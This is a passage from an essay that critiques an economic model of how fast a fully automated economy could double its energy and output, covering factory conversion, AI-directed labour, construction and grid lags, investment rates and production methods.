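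One reason is that most capital is already producing things people want. Another is that much of the surplus consists of houses, shops and offices, which can't generate electricity or make steel. Letting people postpone buying cars and other durable goods makes almost no difference either, because these goods account for less than 2 percent of consumption in his model.

Conversion seems to have mattered much more during the Second World War, when the government wanted to change what about 40 percent of the economy produced. Factories could switch to weapons without much more steel or copper than before, largely because the metal and energy they needed were diverted from civilian production. In Binder's model, however, the supply of energy and metals itself has to double, and converting a car plant to make robots adds nothing to the electricity supply.

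Car plants are also less available for conversion in Binder's model than they were in 1942. The government could take them over then because it had stopped passenger car production, but Binder keeps consumption at today's level. In his fastest-growing economy, motor vehicles make up more than three times their present share of output, presumably because mines and construction sites need so many trucks. A planner would therefore have little reason to close vehicle plants.

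The car companies mainly contributed managers and engineers to wartime aircraft production. In a fully automated economy, AI would do that work, so a converted company would no longer bring scarce expertise.

Binder appears to have tested reuse without construction lags. If so, he left out one of the main benefits of reuse, that an existing building can be ready sooner. Conversion could still speed up the first robot factories or data centers considerably, and Forethought expects it to help robot production in the early years. But it is unlikely to change how long the country needs to double its energy supply.

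### Getting more from human workers

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, and they think this could happen within a few years. It would not require unemployed workers, idle factories or advanced robots.

The estimate multiplies three gains:

- Workers become about twice as productive, because AI gives everyone the kind of advice that would bring them up to the level of the best.
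- Organizations become about three times as productive, because AI plans as well as the best-run companies do now.
- The number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs.

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. They call the essay a rough research note and say they are uncertain about all three numbers.

The first two gains would raise output per unit of capacity, the term a in the output identity. The third depends on people moving out of work that AI has taken over. In comments on the forum version of the essay, one reader doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide and many office workers might not want to switch. Another commenter relayed David Manheim's objection that the best workers may be many times better than average, which would make the estimate too low.

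Materials are the larger problem. A well-run car plant may need half as many hours of work per car, but it needs almost as much steel. Tenfold physical output across the whole economy would require close to ten times the steel and electricity. The planner in Binder's model takes 4.9 years to reach eight times today's energy output, even with full automation, plants running around the clock and no construction lags. This is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain in a few years from directing people better. Such a gain is more plausible for products that take a lot of labor and little material.

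The gains from better organization may also be much smaller than threefold. Binder uses government data showing that a plant in the top tenth of its industry produces roughly 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes only about a third of the spread between strong and weak plants to things AI could improve, such as management. Forethought compares whole companies rather than plants, and the best companies often have the best workers too, so multiplying the gains from better organization and better workers probably counts some of the same advantage twice.

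Wartime aircraft plants are a useful comparison because they had huge orders and strong pressure to improve. Their total factor productivity rose by a factor of 3.5 on the higher of Ilzetzki's two measures, well short of ten, and that was in a single industry that was switching to line production.

Even a modest gain from AI direction would help. If every plant produced 20 percent more from the same capital, r in the simple model would rise from 0.6 to 0.72 and k would fall from 3 to 2.5. Their product would stay the same, so the doubling time would fall by a sixth, from 4.5 years to about 3.7.

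### If some jobs still need people

Binder's most important assumption is that AI and robots can do everything on the first day. The economists Jones and Tonetti show why a few remaining human tasks could matter. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Better machines help only with the tasks they can do, so the remaining tasks limit overall growth.

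Binder replies that people freed from automated jobs can do the remaining ones. If humans have to do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before the economy runs out of workers. By the same arithmetic, doubling output requires automating only half of all work.

That is a good answer for the economy as a whole, but it assumes that anyone can do any job. If robots can't yet install high-voltage equipment, the country needs more electricians, and a former accountant may take years to become one. Toolmakers were similarly scarce in 1940, despite high unemployment.

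### Investors, gears and chips

No real economy has a planner with perfect foresight. Binder acknowledges that investors may take time to redirect their money, which would delay growth. He also points out that the economy will probably have shifted toward automation and capital goods before AI can do every job, which would give the expansion a head start. His model includes neither effect.

Investors would have a strong incentive to buy robots, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. A steel mill or power plant takes much longer to pay off, so its owner has to believe the boom will last. Machinery makers would have to increase their share of the economy 16-fold, knowing that demand could collapse once growth slowed. American toolmakers hesitated to expand in 1940 for the same reason, and the government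 had to guarantee their orders.

This makes the model better evidence of what an economy could do than of what it would do. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly objected that Binder had shown an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

Using only 71 sectors also hides shortages of particular parts. "Machinery" covers both tractors and precision gears, so the planner can in effect turn spare tractor production into robot joints. Binder's model passes 20 million robots around the fourth year. He considers this broadly consistent with Epoch AI's work on humanoid parts, which he summarizes as 5 to 15 million robots a year by 2030. But Epoch AI's figures depend on gear makers expanding aggressively, which can't be tested in a model with 71 sectors.

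Chips could be another hidden shortage. When a reader of the first essay suggested that chips might limit growth, Binder replied that they make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but added that he had not investigated in detail and might be missing a bottleneck inside a larger sector. An input can limit production even if it makes up a small share of total cost. Aluminum was a small part of the American economy in 1941, but a shortage of it still delayed aircraft production.

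### Permits and the electricity grid

The model's lags are short. In his third essay, Binder sets the time for regulation to zero and assumes that builders always match the fastest projects on record. Electricity projects currently take much longer. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, new generating plants typically take several years and high-voltage transmission lines often take seven to ten years or more, including permits, environmental review and lawsuits. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive.

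Using all the spare capacity of American utilities would raise their output by at most 39 percent, so doubling it would require new plants. If those plants take four years to open, energy output can't double in 2.4 years, however many robots are available. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating their own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

Binder leaves out order backlogs because they reflect how many customers are waiting rather than how long a product takes to make. Leaving them out is reasonable once suppliers have expanded, but during the transition backlogs are part of the delay, as they were for machine tools in 1941.

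He also argues that regulation can't stop the expansion for good, because the work would move to a more permissive state or country. This may be true of the world as a whole, but a country that wants to expand quickly at home still has to build its own power plants and get permission for them.

### How much people would have to save

Holding consumption at today's level is a demanding assumption once output grows. The 2.4-year doubling requires investment to pass 60 percent of output by the second year and approach 90 percent by the fourth. Private investment is now about 18 percent of American GDP, and even war production in the 1940s took only about 40 percent of output. People would consume as much as they do now but would have to put off nearly all the benefits of growth.

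Binder therefore also calculates how long the first doubling of energy takes if people invest a fixed share of output, with plants running around the clock:

| Share of output invested | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Investing more than about 70 percent doesn't speed up the expansion, because the industries that make capital goods can't grow any faster. Even with 20 percent invested, close to today's share, energy output would double in under six years if there were no lags. Investing less slows the expansion by a year or two, about as much as a half-year construction lag does.

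### Better production methods

Binder assumes in the main model that factories keep using today's methods, which probably makes the projected growth too slow. A company without human workers doesn't need offices, driver's cabs or a payroll department. It could also buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage when the economy doubles every year. He estimates that with changes like these, and no new inventions, an economy with the right mix of industries could double in four to eight months instead of about a year. He has not recalculated the transition from today's economy, during which construction lags would offset some of the gain.

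Some of the faster methods are old ones that use more labor and less equipment per unit of output, as American factories did in the 1940s. If labor were free, the economy of 1947 could have reproduced its capital more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017, so robots would make such methods attractive again. These methods may also help explain the speed of the wartime build-up, since a new plant needed less machinery for a given output as long as it could find workers.

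Switching away from fossil fuels, by contrast, would slow growth. Binder's fastest growth estimates assume fossil fuels, and he expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. In his estimates for an economy that has already reached the best mix of industries, switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to a year and a half, and nuclear power does nearly the same. When a reader objected that four hours of storage was far too little for a reliable supply, Binder agreed.
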